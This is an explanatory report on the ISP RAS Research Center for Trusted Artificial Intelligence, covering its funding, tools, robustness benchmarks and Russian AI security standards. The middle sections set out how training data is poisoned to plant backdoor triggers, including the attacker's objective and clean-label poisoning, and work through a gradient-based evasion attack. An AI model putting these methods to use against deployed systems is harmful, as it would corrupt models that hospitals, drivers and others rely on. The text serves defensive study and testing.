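# The ISP RAS Research Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence

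## What the centre is, who runs it and who pays for it

The Research Center for Trusted Artificial Intelligence is part of the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences (ISP RAS), in Moscow. ISP RAS opened it in 2021 with support from Russia's federal project "Artificial Intelligence". The centre's researchers study how machine-learning systems fail, both on their own and under attack, and write software to test for and reduce these weaknesses. ISP RAS itself dates from 1994 and works on software that other software depends on, such as operating systems, compilers and tools that check code for errors.

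Most public information about the centre comes from ISP RAS itself. The main exception is funding, for which the government, other grant winners and the press have published their own figures.

### What "trusted" means

"Trusted AI" translates the Russian *doverennyi iskusstvennyi intellekt*. Arutyun Avetisyan, the director of ISP RAS, describes the term as fairly new in *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* ("Trusted Artificial Intelligence", 2024) and uses it for AI technologies that are protected and safe. His position makes this the closest thing the centre has to its own definition. The definition is somewhat ambiguous, since the Russian word *bezopasnost* means both security against an attacker and safety for the user.

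A year later, in slides for a January 2025 talk, *Системное программирование и технологии создания доверенных систем* ("System programming and technologies for creating trusted systems"), the director equated trustedness with security "in this context" when discussing software in general (Avetisyan, 2025). For AI, the director wrote that cybersecurity is only one part of trustedness. The other part, called the socio-humanitarian side in the slides, includes the honesty of generative models and the manipulation of individuals or public opinion.

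The broader sense follows the national AI strategy, which sets Russian policy to 2030. Presidential Decree 490 created the strategy in 2019, and Decree 124 of 15 February 2024 amended it and added a definition of trusted AI technologies. Under that definition, the technologies must meet security standards, and their developers must have taken account of objectivity, non-discrimination and ethics. Their use must also exclude any possibility of harming people, violating their basic rights and freedoms, or damaging the interests of society and the state.

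This is a far more demanding standard than resistance to attack. An engineer can measure how often a model fails against a list of known attacks, but no test can establish that it will never harm anyone. The centre had also chosen its name and written its programme before the strategy defined the word, more than two years after the centre opened. Most of its tools deal with security, although some, such as those for detecting bias in models, are directly relevant to the broader definition.

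### How the centre came to ISP RAS

The Russian government opened a competition for AI research centres on 15 July 2021, with a budget of 5.4 billion roubles. According to Skoltech's *Russian government announces competitive selection of AI research centers* (2021), the government's Analytical Center ran the competition and the Ministry of Economic Development supervised the federal project behind it. The 14 eligible areas included tools for analysing and verifying AI systems, and ISP RAS was already doing similar work on ordinary programs.

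A working group of 16 experts under Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko picked six winners that autumn. ICT.Moscow's *Six AI Research Centers in Russia Chosen for Grants of $14 Million* (2021) lists them: ISP RAS, the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech), the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT), Innopolis University, ITMO University and the Higher School of Economics (HSE). ISP RAS was the only winner that was not a university.

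The panel's reasons for choosing it do not appear to be public. Avetisyan says the centre was founded because traditional analysis can deal with machine-learning libraries but cannot fully check a model. Since 2002, ISP RAS has worked on tools that find errors in programs by analysing their code during development. But a neural network keeps most of its information in numerical parameters set by training, so reading the code around it reveals little about how it will behave. Someone may have tampered with the training data, or a ready-made model from an outside source may contain hidden behaviour or malicious software.

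If the old tools only partly apply, then experience in building them is not enough, and the centre also needs people who know machine learning. Its early work is consistent with this. *Доверенный искусственный интеллект* (Turdakov, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2022; again "Trusted Artificial Intelligence"), an overview of the centre's first results, describes the trusted frameworks as the main applied result of 2022. These are checked versions of two standard machine-learning libraries, so producing them is a code-analysis task. For work on the models themselves, the centre relied heavily on partners. Only ten of the paper's 20 authors list ISP RAS as an affiliation.

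### People and partners

Avetisyan, a full member of the Academy and a deputy to its president, was still signing as director of ISP RAS in early 2025. It is less clear who runs the centre from day to day, but it is probably Denis Turdakov, first author and contact for the 2022 overview. The Math-Net.Ru page *Turdakov Denis Yur'evich*, in the Steklov Mathematical Institute's database, links him to the centre. In May 2026 he was still at ISP RAS and presenting its work on standards in Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov (2026), *Разработка безопасного ПО, реализующего технологии ИИ* ("Developing secure software that implements AI technologies"). None of this confirms his title. One research group has a named leader, the mathematician Alexander Gasnikov, who runs the work on federated learning, a way for several organisations to train one model without handing over their data.

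The fullest list of the centre's partners is in ISP RAS's annual catalogue, *Сборник Технологий 2024* (2024) ("Technology Collection 2024"). The academic partners are MIPT, Skoltech, Innopolis University, Lobachevsky University in Nizhny Novgorod, two units of Moscow State University, and two institutes of the Academy of Sciences, one of them the Joint Supercomputer Center. MIPT, Skoltech and Innopolis also won grants for their own centres in the same 2021 competition, which funded six centres in all.

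The centre's industrial partners are the antivirus maker Kaspersky Lab and three firms less known abroad, EC-Leasing, Interprocom and Technoprom. A partner might help pay for research or only try out a prototype. ISP RAS says that Kaspersky and EC-Leasing use its trusted AI technologies, but the only evidence for this is its own statement. It makes no such claim about Interprocom or Technoprom.

The centre's size is hard to determine, and none of the figures below is a count of paid staff. Math-Net.Ru's *Research Center of the Trusted Artificial Intelligence ISP RAS*, a page marked 2025 with no exact date, lists 162 people, 293 authors and 548 publications, but doesn't explain how they were counted. The publication total looks high compared with the institute's own figure, in its January 2025 slides, of more than 70 articles on trusted AI in leading conferences and journals. This is possibly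 because the database credits the centre with papers on any subject by anyone linked to it, while ISP RAS counts only the better outlets. The 162 people probably include many whose main job is elsewhere, as the 2022 author list suggests.

### The money

Each winner in 2021 could receive up to 1 billion roubles (about 14 million dollars at the time) through 2024. The programme's state budget was 5.4 billion roubles, an average of 900 million per centre. Money from other sources was to bring the total to 7 billion.

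Reports differ on how much of that sum industry had to provide. Subtracting 5.4 billion from 7 billion leaves 1.6 billion, or 23 per cent, but *Vyacheslav Fedulov*, a Realnoe Vremya interview from the period, puts the outside share at a third. The plan may have changed between announcements. These figures are totals for six centres, and the amounts that ISP RAS received and its partners paid do not appear to be public.

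The first grants ran out at the end of 2024. In June 2025 the ministry chose seven winners from 19 applications for a new round, which officials call the third wave (the second, from 2023, went to centres for particular industries such as health care and transport). Each winner gets about 301 million roubles for 2025 and 375 million for 2026, and industrial partners must cover at least 30 per cent of the budget every year (Skoltech, 2025). The new grant averages 338 million a year. The first came to about 333 million a year, at its ceiling and over what officials describe as a three-year cycle, so state support has stayed about level before inflation.

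HSE's *AI Research Centre* lists ISP RAS among the seven winners, along with the other five winners of 2021 and one newcomer, Moscow State University. It names the institute but not the trusted AI centre, which leaves a little doubt about where the new money goes. Two facts suggest that it goes to the centre. "Safety, trust and explainability" is one of the third wave's five research themes, according to the Ministry of Economic Development's 2026 slides, *Координация научной повестки в области ИИ в России* ("Coordinating the AI research agenda in Russia"). Avetisyan had also set out plans for the centre for 2025 to 2027 before the competition was decided: more research on protecting models, more work on large models, and the transfer of finished products to fields such as medicine. The grant covers only 2025 and 2026.

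The industrial partners' current contribution can only be estimated. ISP RAS must raise at least 290 million roubles over the two years if the 30 per cent is a share of the whole budget, or about 200 million if it is a share of the grant. ITMO reports 340 million from its partners, which include Sberbank and the oil company Tatneft. ISP RAS's 2024 list of partners includes no oil company, and it is unclear who is paying.

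### Targets and results

The performance targets in the centre's grant agreement do not appear to be public either. The targets for the federal project as a whole are public, and they are mostly about publications. The Ministry of Science and Higher Education's *В 2024 году публикации по теме «Искусственный интеллект» превысили контрольные значения* ("In 2024 publications on artificial intelligence exceeded the target values") reports 165 articles in first-quartile journals, the most cited quarter of their field, against a plan of 90. Russia's h-index in AI, which combines the number of papers with how often others cite them, reached 78 against a plan of 56.

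The centre beat its plan by more than 80 per cent, which may reflect a low target as much as productive research. The number of papers also does not show whether the centre has achieved its stated purpose of making AI systems harder to attack.

By its own account, the centre has published steadily. Turdakov and colleagues reported that by autumn 2022 it had nine papers at A* conferences, the top grade in a widely used ranking, and seven in first-quartile journals. The figure of more than 70 for 2024 covers the same two categories, so the centre published far more in the following two years than in the first. Independent referees decide what these conferences and journals accept, so publication there provides some outside check on the work.

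The state judges the centre by its papers at A* conferences, which may be getting harder to publish. President Vladimir Putin has set a goal of at least 450 A* papers by 2030, but the Ministry of Economic Development warns in its 2026 slides that most of these conferences restrict Russian scientists. The ministry also complains of a 70-day approval process for foreigners who take part in Russian AI research, and of a shortage of computing power.

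### Contracts, licences and teaching

The centre follows a business model that ISP RAS developed long before the centre existed. ISP RAS says it does contract research for companies and the state, applies the results at partner firms, and trains students on the same projects. It compares itself to university laboratories at Stanford and MIT and to state research organisations such as France's INRIA and Germany's Fraunhofer. Foreign companies have also taken part, with Samsung opening a joint laboratory at the institute in 2009 and Huawei in 2019.

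Under an unusual licence, the customer funds further research and development of the tool directly instead of paying royalties. In return it receives a non-exclusive right to use the tool, while ISP RAS keeps the exclusive rights or passes the code to an open-source community. Exceptions are possible case by case. A company can therefore pay for an improvement that a competitor later uses. This is arguably good for security tools, since a fix made for one user reaches the others. The arrangement also makes the institute's income depend on customers who want the next version, so development of a tool with few paying users may stop when the grant ends.

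Students do much of the work. ISP RAS runs departments of system programming at Moscow State University, MIPT and HSE. Undergraduates attend its lectures from their first year, and those who join the departments in their third year start work on the institute's projects and receive a special stipend. The institute says more than 200 students and 50 postgraduates work on such projects across the whole institute, some of them at laboratories in Veliky Novgorod, Orel and Yerevan.

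The centre's course at Sirius University, on the Black Sea coast, is a yearly programme called "Trusted Artificial Intelligence", which ISP RAS has run since 2023 with MIPT, Skoltech, the Moscow AI institute AIRI, Innopolis and Lobachevsky University. Centre staff have written a training course for users of the Trusted AI Platform, their software for testing and defending models, and have taught participants in the Sirius programme. The institute says applications tripled in 2024 but gives no starting number.

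The Ivannikov ISPRAS Open conference is the best known of the annual meetings that ISP RAS organises. The engineering society IEEE published papers from the 2020 and 2022 editions, including descriptions of two of the institute's own tools, Sydr and DocMarking. The centre later used Sydr to find errors in machine-learning libraries. DocMarking hides watermarks in documents to trace leaks. Some of the centre's early studies of attacks on image classifiers appeared at a smaller workshop, the Ivannikov Readings. The papers from these meetings are useful for technical detail, but they are weaker evidence of outside approval than the A* papers because ISP RAS both hosts the meetings and makes the tools.

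## How the centre tests and protects a model

A machine-learning model can become vulnerable at any stage from the collection of its training data to its daily use, and Avetisyan groups the threats by stage. An attacker may poison the training data, hide a backdoor in a ready-made model, or exploit an error in the software libraries that run it. Once the model is in use, they can feed it misleading inputs, trigger a backdoor planted earlier, or steal the model or the data behind it. The centre works on all of these threats, but its tools are much more developed for some than for others.

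### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

In a simple poisoning attack, someone adds a small mark to a few training pictures and gives those pictures a false label. A model trained on them learns its normal task, and also learns to give the false label whenever the mark appears. The mark is the trigger, and the hidden behaviour is a backdoor. An attacker who controls the training can aim for both results at once by minimising

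(1 − λ) × (error on clean pictures) + λ × (error in giving the attacker's label to marked pictures),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the backdoor counts. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean pictures. The model therefore passes an ordinary accuracy test, which contains no marked ones.

Checking the labels by hand does not always reveal an attack on the training data. Suppose an attacker wants the model to classify a particular picture of a dog as a fish. They slightly alter a picture of a fish so that it still looks like a fish but produces nearly the same internal values in the network as the dog picture. The label "fish" is correct, so the person checking it has no reason to object. After training on such pictures, the model classifies the dog as a fish.

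Avetisyan describes two defences, both from researchers outside the centre. The first removes neurons that rarely become active, since these probably store the trigger. The second uses explanation methods to find the trigger in a picture, cuts it out, and fills the gap with a generative model. In early 2024 the centre was working on its own algorithms against hidden poisoning of images, and that December Avetisyan announced that tools against poisoning existed. In *Безопасная разработка технологий ИИ* ("Secure development of AI technologies", May 2025), Vartan Padaryan, who heads a laboratory at ISP RAS, still listed the institute's detector for poisoning and backdoors as in development. Both statements can be true if the 2024 tools were prototypes.

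A backdoor can also come in the weights of a downloaded model, where ordinary code analysis will not find it. Svace, the institute's static analyser, searches code without running it for instructions that are wrong in any program, such as reading beyond the end of a block of memory, but no single weight is wrong in that way. A harmful model and a harmless one can run on identical code, and they differ only in their answers to inputs that contain the trigger.

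Malicious code inside a model file is easier to deal with. Many developers save models with pickle, a Python format that can run commands when someone opens the file. In slides from February 2025, Padaryan recommends SafeTensors, a format that stores only the model's numbers and their description, and says the centre has dropped pickle from its own platform.

### TrustFlow and TrustTorch

The institute's older methods work best on the libraries. TensorFlow and PyTorch, the libraries most developers have used to build neural networks, contain more than 10 million and 7 million lines of code respectively. TrustFlow and TrustTorch are the versions of these libraries that ISP RAS has checked and repaired.

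Turdakov and colleagues report that the researchers first looked for the parts of each library that an attacker could reach. They chose the component that loads models, because trained models often come from untrusted sources. They then used fuzzing and static analysis. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of unusual or damaged inputs and records the crashes. The institute's fuzzing tool, Sydr, also works out which inputs would reach parts of the program that earlier ones missed. By October 2022 fuzzing had found seven errors in PyTorch and one in TensorFlow. Static analysis with Svace found another 13 in PyTorch and eight in TensorFlow.

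Some of this has outside support. In workshop slides, ISP RAS (2022) counted ten fixes for errors found by fuzzing, two of them in related libraries, and the projects' maintainers had accepted nine. The maintainers have no connection to the centre and no reason to accept a useless patch, so this is better evidence than most of what the institute publishes about its tools.

Static analysis takes more work than the error counts suggest, because someone has to read every warning. The same slides list 535 critical warnings from Svace for TensorFlow, of which the researchers had confirmed 38 and marked 87 as "won't fix". For PyTorch, they had confirmed 41 of 122 and marked 18 as "won't fix". More than half of the warnings for each library apparently had neither label yet.

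Large parts of both libraries are written in Python, which needs different testing tools from the C and C++ code underneath. *Python Fuzzing for Trustworthy Machine Learning Frameworks* (2024) describes a procedure for fuzzing the Python code, trimming the collection of test inputs, sorting the crashes by severity, and measuring how much of the code the tests reached. The institute also checks outside components that the libraries depend on, such as the image library OpenCV and the video library FFmpeg.

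The work has to start again with each release, because new versions bring new code. The first trusted versions, in 2022, used PyTorch 1.11.0 and TensorFlow 2.8.2. By the time of ISP RAS's 2024 catalogue, there were versions of TrustTorch based on PyTorch 1.11.0, 2.0.0 and 2.3.0, and of TrustFlow based on TensorFlow 2.12 and 2.16.1. The maintainers of the ordinary libraries accepted many of the repairs, so TrustTorch's advantages are probably the repeated checking and an institute in Moscow that answers for the result. Having a responsible institute matters to the state, which has put TrustTorch through military trials, and it matters under the draft AI standard, which would require trusted frameworks for training.

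A model can be unsafe even if the library that runs it has no errors. TrustTorch will load a model with a backdoor and run it correctly, so the model will still give the attacker's label when the trigger appears. TrustTorch also does not stop evasion attacks, which do not require an error in the code.

### Keeping data and models from leaking

The centre works on federated learning because hospitals and banks often cannot pool their records. The participants exchange changes to the model instead of data. These messages are large, and Avetisyan says communication can take up to 95 per cent of training time. Gasnikov's group reduces communication by compressing the messages, skipping some rounds of exchange, and temporarily simplifying the model.

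Avetisyan credits this work with cutting communication by up to 15 times and training time by up to five. Both figures could be right if communication took about 86 per cent of the original training time, since a fifteenth of that plus the remaining 14 per cent is about a fifth of the total. But a hospital should not expect the same reductions, because both figures are maxima and Avetisyan does not say which model, network or baseline they come from. The two papers cited for them are mathematical studies of distributed variational inequalities, a class of problems that includes training two models against each other.

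ISP RAS has tried federated learning on medical data through its centre for digital medicine. With Yandex and Sechenov University, it trained a network to detect atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder, from electrocardiograms. The institute and the university each supplied its own recordings. The 2024 catalogue reports high sensitivity and specificity but gives no numbers. In May 2025 the institute's own federated learning tool was still in development, and Padaryan named the open-source libraries PySyft and Flower as the ones in use.

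An attacker may be able to recover training data from the finished model even if the records stay on site. One defence is differentially private training, which adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. The noise usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The institute uses Opacus for this training, an outside tool that works with PyTorch and TrustTorch but not with TensorFlow.

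A competitor can also copy a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers, a process called distillation. Padaryan also listed a tool against this as in development. The centre also works on watermarks for datasets. An owner can use them to check whether someone trained a network on their data and to help prove the theft, although they cannot prevent it.

### An evasion attack worked by hand

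The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A linear classifier takes 1,000 inputs, each the brightness, from 0 to 1, of one point in a picture. It multiplies each input by a weight of either +0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "something else". One picture has a total of 0.4, so the classifier labels it "stop sign".

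The attacker now lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change reduces the score by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, but 1,000 of them together reduce it by 0.5. The new score is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the answer changes to "something else".

No point in the picture has changed by more than 1 per cent of the brightness scale, which is between two and three of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file, so a person would not see the difference. The attack works because every small change pushes the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.016, because most of the changes would cancel out.

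A neural network has no single weight for each input, but the attacker can calculate how the error would respond to a small change in each one. This quantity, the gradient, takes the place of the weight:

new input = old input + ε × sign(gradient of the error),

where ε is the size of the step. In a well-known example that Avetisyan reproduces, a step of 0.007 turns a picture that a network labels "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence into one that it labels "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent. Repeating the step several times makes the attack stronger. An attacker can also compute a printed pattern that works from many angles and distances. The centre's researchers gave a vision system further training so that it still recognised a person wearing such a pattern on a T-shirt, although Avetisyan gives no success rate.

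Keeping a model secret gives limited protection, because an input that fools one model often fools another, so an attacker can prepare it on a substitute. Turdakov and colleagues also report successful attacks on other kinds of model, in two systems from the centre's partners. One is a neural network that outlines regions in X-ray images, and the other is a set of decision trees that estimates a person's age from gene activity. The attackers had full access to the model in both cases.

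### What a robustness test measures

Turdakov and colleagues explain that a robustness result means little without the model's accuracy and speed, because it is easy to build a model that no evasion attack can fool. For example, a model that answers "stop sign" to every picture will never change its answer.

*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for video classifiers, is an example of a fuller test. The paper credits the benchmark to Moscow State University, not the centre, but three of the five authors have also published for the centre or as its staff. The benchmark attacks 19 models using 100 videos of human actions from Kinetics-400, a standard collection. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8/255, about three times the step in the worked example. Attackers with full access to a model got 20 rounds to improve the attack, and those who could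 only see its answers got 200.

The benchmark reports clean accuracy, the share of correct answers before the attack, and robust accuracy, the share after it. It also reports the attack success rate, which counts only videos the model classified correctly before the attack, so that a poor model's ordinary mistakes aren't counted as successful attacks.

UniFormerV2 had the highest accuracy on clean videos, at 86.7 per cent, but the attacks reduced it to 27.0 per cent. TAdaFormer's accuracy fell less, from 80.0 to 40.4 per cent, so the model with the highest clean accuracy was not the most accurate under attack. The test used 100 videos, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

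Plinskiy and colleagues also tried simple defences that alter a video before the model receives it. Against the repeated form of the gradient attack, rotating the video raised average accuracy from 5.2 to 14.0 per cent, which is still too low to be useful in practice. Against a different attack, cropping and resizing raised it from 9.2 to 56.0 per cent. A defence that looks good against one attack may do very little against another, so testing against only a few attacks can overstate how well it works.

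The benchmark also shows that a defence can reduce a model's accuracy. StAdv, a weak attack, succeeded on 9.6 per cent of videos with no defence. Rotation cut this to 7.7 per cent, but accuracy fell from 67.0 to 63.5 per cent. Since fewer attacks succeeded, the loss probably came from the rotation itself, which made the model misread videos it would otherwise have got right. An operator using this defence would see such errors even when nobody was attacking.

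### Training a model to resist

In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and corrects it on the attacked inputs, so that the model itself becomes more resistant. The centre has applied this to image-quality metrics, which are programs that estimate how good a picture looks to people. Companies use such metrics to compare image-compression software, and some search engines use them to rank pictures. Someone who can fool the metric can raise the score of a poor product without improving it.

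*BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) presents a metric that compares a distorted picture with its original. All three researchers list the centre as an affiliation. Ordinary adversarial training is a problem here because it needs a correct answer for every attacked picture, and the attack may slightly change how the picture looks. The researchers leave some pictures in each training batch unattacked, as anchors, and penalise the model when an attacked picture's score rises above that of an anchor that people rated higher, or falls below that of one they rated lower.

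They prove that this limits the error. If the anchors' scores are accurate to within ε, every other picture has anchors within η of its true rating both above and below, and the penalty is at most δ on a rating scale of length R, then no score in the batch is wrong by more than ε + η + Rδ. In their example, on a ten-point scale, the limit is 0.1 + 0.25 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.45. The limit holds only if the penalty is that small. Training can make it small for the attacks it includes, but a new attack may raise it, so testing is still necessary.

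The test used four attacks that were not part of the training, all with full access to the model. It measured how well the metric's ranking of pictures agreed with people's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On KADID-10k, a standard set of pictures, agreement under attack was between 0.60 and 0.84, compared with between 0.30 and 0.57 without the defence. The anchor method gained up to 0.30 over the undefended model but at most 0.05 over earlier defences, so most of the benefit comes from adversarial training in general. On clean pictures, the metric matched or beat earlier ones on five benchmarks. That comparison did not include the same network before adversarial training, so it does not show how much accuracy, if any, the defence loses on clean pictures.

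Video metrics have the same weakness. *FS-IQA* (2025), a paper on certified protection for image-quality metrics, cites an attack by Gotin, Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin that carries over from images to video.

Certified protection aims for a mathematical guarantee rather than a good test result. In early work under the centre's programme, Skoltech researchers found a way to limit the probability that a model fails when its input changes randomly according to a known distribution. This method suits changes caused by rain, blur or a badly mounted camera, but it is less reassuring against an attacker, who picks the worst change available.

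### The Trusted AI Platform

The Trusted AI Platform is meant to bring these tools together. Its core does routine work for developers, tracking versions of models and data, scheduling experiments, and making results repeatable. The centre has added a standard way to describe a model, so that a new attack or defence can connect to it without special programming. Customers can run the platform in the cloud or on their own machines.

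It is harder to tell which of the tools are ready. The institute's 2024 catalogue announced a stable release that included many tools and had been revised after trials at partner firms. But in May 2025, Padaryan listed many of the same functions as in development. A road map that Padaryan and colleagues presented on 13 May 2026 has ticks next to only some of them.

| Function | 2024 catalogue | May 2025 | May 2026 road map |
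|---|---|---|---|
| Test for evasion | Released | In development, with the outside tool RobustBench in the meantime | Done |
| Defence against evasion | Released | In development | Done |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Tools to find and remove backdoors released | Detector in development | Test done, defences due by the end of June |
| Extraction of private data | Protection released | Outside tools | Test done, defences due by the end of June |
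| Unusual or changing data | Detector released | In development | Out-of-distribution test due by the end of September |

The road map begins in the third quarter of 2025 with "general architecture", which is odd because the platform had a stable release the year before. The centre may have been rebuilding the platform under its new grant and rewriting the 2024 tools, which would have been research versions. If so, the 2024 announcement was accurate, but the product it described would soon be replaced. The other possibility is that "stable" described only the platform's core and that some of the tools were never finished.

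The unticked items were not overdue in May 2026, and the centre may have completed them since. The road map shows that the centre built the tests first, so for a time a customer could learn that a model was open to poisoning or privacy attacks but would need other software to fix it. The same presentation also lists detection of out-of-distribution data among the tools already connected to the platform. Detecting such data in use is a different job from testing how a model copes with it, which might explain the missing tick.

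By May 2026 the platform could handle models that classify images, video, tables and time series, find or outline objects in images, or predict a number from a table. Support for text classification was due by the end of June and for time series forecasting by the end of September. The platform suits cameras, sensors and credit scoring much better than chatbots. One of the connected tools controls the output of large language models, but in 2025 the institute relied on two outside tools, Garak and JailbreakBench, to test whether a prompt could make such a model break its rules. The institute's own work on testing language models, including the SLAVA test, mostly concerns their answers on history and politics.

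## How AI software is to be judged secure

The centre's tools can measure how a model behaves under attack, but someone still has to decide which checks a product must pass before a ministry or hospital relies on it. In Russia, the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC) does much of this by setting rules for protecting information and certifying products against them. ISP RAS has been FSTEC's competence centre for secure development and code analysis since 2019 and has now drafted a standard for AI software.

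### The precedent in system software

The institute's model for AI comes from its work on Linux and other open-source code. Many Russian products contain the same open-source components, so without cooperation each company would have to check the same code itself. On FSTEC's initiative, ISP RAS set up a centre for research on the security of system software, where companies and universities share this work. The centre has more than 50 participating organisations, according to the ISP RAS catalogue for 2024. They include Kaspersky, Yandex's cloud business, the database developer Postgres Professional and the federal nuclear centre VNIIEF.

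By 2024 the participants had examined more than 45,000 warnings from Svace, the institute's static analyser, and a second party had independently rechecked over 17,500 of them. The main Linux kernel had accepted more than 420 of the participants' fixes, and projects such as OpenSSL and QEMU had accepted about 120 more. Even if every kernel fix began as a Svace warning, only about one warning in a hundred led to an accepted kernel fix, which is a good reason to divide the work of reviewing them. As with PyTorch, outside maintainers decided which fixes to accept.

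Avetisyan proposed in 2024 to extend this arrangement to AI. Companies would stop competing over basic security and jointly build and control a repository of trusted components. The Academy of Sciences would bring together the state, business and research institutes. Avetisyan also wanted regulation to depend on how a system is used, ranging from self-regulation to compulsory state certification based on software tools. According to the same article, a government strategy session on AI in September 2023, chaired by Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin, supported creating a repository. The article mentions no budget or deadline.

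The Linux approach suits machine-learning libraries because thousands of developers run the same PyTorch code, so one repair helps them all. It is less suited to trained models, because two hospitals may use networks with different weights, and retraining one to resist an attack does not protect the other. The maintainers of a model repository would also have to vouch for how each model behaves, which they cannot establish by analyzing code.

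### The draft standard from a developer's side

ISP RAS wrote the draft AI standard in technical committee 362, which handles information-protection standards under FSTEC. Its title translates as "Information protection. Development of secure software that implements artificial intelligence technologies". The draft covers predictive AI, such as image classifiers, and generative AI. Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov presented its main provisions in May 2026.

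Suppose a company trains a neural network to outline tumours in X-ray images and sells a program that uses it. The standard would apply to the network's weights and to the software that runs it, including any guardrails that restrict its output. It would also apply to add-ons such as document search, calls to other programs, and AI agents. The training software would count as part of the product only if the company intended its customers to train models themselves. If not, the company would still have to meet the standard's requirements for how it trains the network.

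A second company might buy the finished network and put it into a hospital records system. Because this product only uses AI, it would remain under GOST R 56939-2024, the general Russian standard for developing secure software. The company would still have to consider the AI-specific requirements when designing the system, modeling threats and running tests.

The AI draft adopts the general standard's processes and adds to some of them. Under process 5.3, on software requirements, the X-ray company would write separate security requirements for the model. It would also have to provide for defences against known attacks and for continuous monitoring once the program is in use. Under process 5.7, on threat modelling, it would consider known weaknesses of AI. Under process 5.19, on non-functional testing, it would simulate an attacker and check the model's quality.

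Two processes are new. Process 5.26, on managing datasets, is meant to keep training data sound and stop anyone from compromising the model through it. The company would have to:

- protect the systems that store and process the data;
- analyse the dataset's security with software tools;
- have more than one person label the data, so that it can compare their answers;
- write rules for managing datasets, and produce reports of the analysis that meet set requirements.

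The tools for this stage filter out unsafe or incorrect data, find and mask personal information, and look for labelling errors, bias and gaps in coverage. Comparing labels should catch careless or dishonest annotators, but it would not catch poisoned pictures with correct labels, such as the altered fish described earlier. The company would depend on the analysis tools to find those.

Process 5.27, secure training, is meant to keep the training environment from introducing weaknesses into the model. The company would protect that environment, apply defences during training, define how it measures training quality and document its procedure. It would also have to use trusted frameworks. Other tools at this stage check the format in which the company saves its model, limit leaks of private data and control the output of language models. One type of tool measures how defences affect each other,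 because a defence against one threat can weaken another.

These are requirements for a process, so two companies could meet all of them and still produce models that differ greatly in robustness. The presentation lists kinds of test but no minimum score. There is a reasonable case for omitting one, because a model's score depends heavily on the attack and a fixed minimum could soon be out of date. But without a minimum, a buyer would need to see the test results as well as a statement that the developer had followed the standard.

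One unnamed development organisation has already tried out the draft. In May 2026 the authors hoped to have it adopted by the end of the year, a plan they called "optimistic". It is unclear whether the draft has advanced since then. Even after adoption, a Russian national standard is normally voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes it compulsory.

### What already binds state systems

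FSTEC issued Order No. 117 on 11 April 2025, and the Ministry of Justice registered it that June. The order has been in force since 1 March 2026, when it replaced Order No. 17 of 2013 (ibtrans.ru, 2026). It applies to the information systems of state bodies, state unitary enterprises and state institutions, and covers non-cryptographic protection. A private company's internal chatbot would ordinarily fall outside it.

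Two points of the order concern AI. Anton Basharin of the security firm Swordfish Security summarises them in *Методика тестирования безопасности систем ИИ* ("A method for testing the security of AI systems", 2026). Point 60 requires protection of the data, the models, their parameters and the processes around them. Point 61 requires an operator to have statistical criteria for unreliable answers and a way to respond to them.

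ibtrans.ru's *Application of new requirements for information protection in state information systems* (March 2026) advised state bodies to begin by writing their own policies, standards and internal rules, and noted that FSTEC had yet to approve its document on specific protective measures. Basharin writes that on 12 April FSTEC approved a methodological document that covers AI in section 3.18. If this is the same document, the order was in force for six weeks without it.

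Russia also has a general AI law, which differs from the one officials first proposed. A spring 2026 draft from the Ministry of Digital Development included a category of trusted models. According to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*, the federal bodies responsible for information security and for countering technical intelligence would have checked these models' security. Operators would have had to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 April.

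The government then cut the bill heavily. By 22 June it was down to 13 articles and applied only to large foundation models with at least a billion parameters, as ServerNews (2026) reported in *Законопроект о регулировании ИИ в России кардинально сократили и упростили* ("Bill on AI regulation in Russia radically cut and simplified"). The State Duma passed it in all three readings within two days in July, and President Putin signed it on the 26th.

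The signed law supports two categories of model, according to *Путин подписал рамочный закон о регулировании ИИ* ("Putin signs framework law on AI regulation") in the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026). Sovereign models may contain only Russian components, while national ones may also use open components from abroad. Both must comply with the law and with "traditional spiritual and moral values". Press accounts of the final version do not mention trusted models, so the category and its security checks were probably dropped. The billion-parameter threshold also excludes most of the image and table classifiers that the centre's platform handles best.

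State AI remains regulated, because Order 117 has no such size limit in the published summaries. The bill also allowed other laws and presidential acts to set special rules for public administration, defence and policing, according to the Moskva news agency's *Госдума одобрила законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* ("State Duma approves bill to support AI development", 2026).

| Document | Latest known status | Relevance to AI security |
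|---|---|---|
| FSTEC Order 117 | Binding on state systems since 1 March 2026 | Protection of models and data, response to unreliable answers |
| FSTEC methodical document | Approved 12 April 2026 | Protective measures, with AI in section 3.18 |
| AI support law | Signed 26 July 2026, in force from 1 September and partly from 1 March 2027 | Large foundation models, with sovereign and national categories |
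| Draft AI standard | Draft in May 2026 | Secure development, including datasets and training |

### The Consortium and its regional pilots

The Consortium for AI Security Research is trying to turn general requirements into procedures that an organisation can follow. The National Technology Centre for Digital Cryptography, the Academy of Cryptography and ISP RAS founded it in 2024 with support from the Ministry of Digital Development. Security companies, universities and an association of financial technology firms then joined.

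It has four working groups. According to Padaryan's slides from February 2025, the security company Positive Technologies leads the first, on legal acts, and the digital cryptography centre leads the second, on testing. Gazinformservice, another security company, leads the third, which is building a register of trusted AI solutions. ISP RAS leads the fourth, on secure development, with Padaryan as chair. Basharin has since taken over the testing group.

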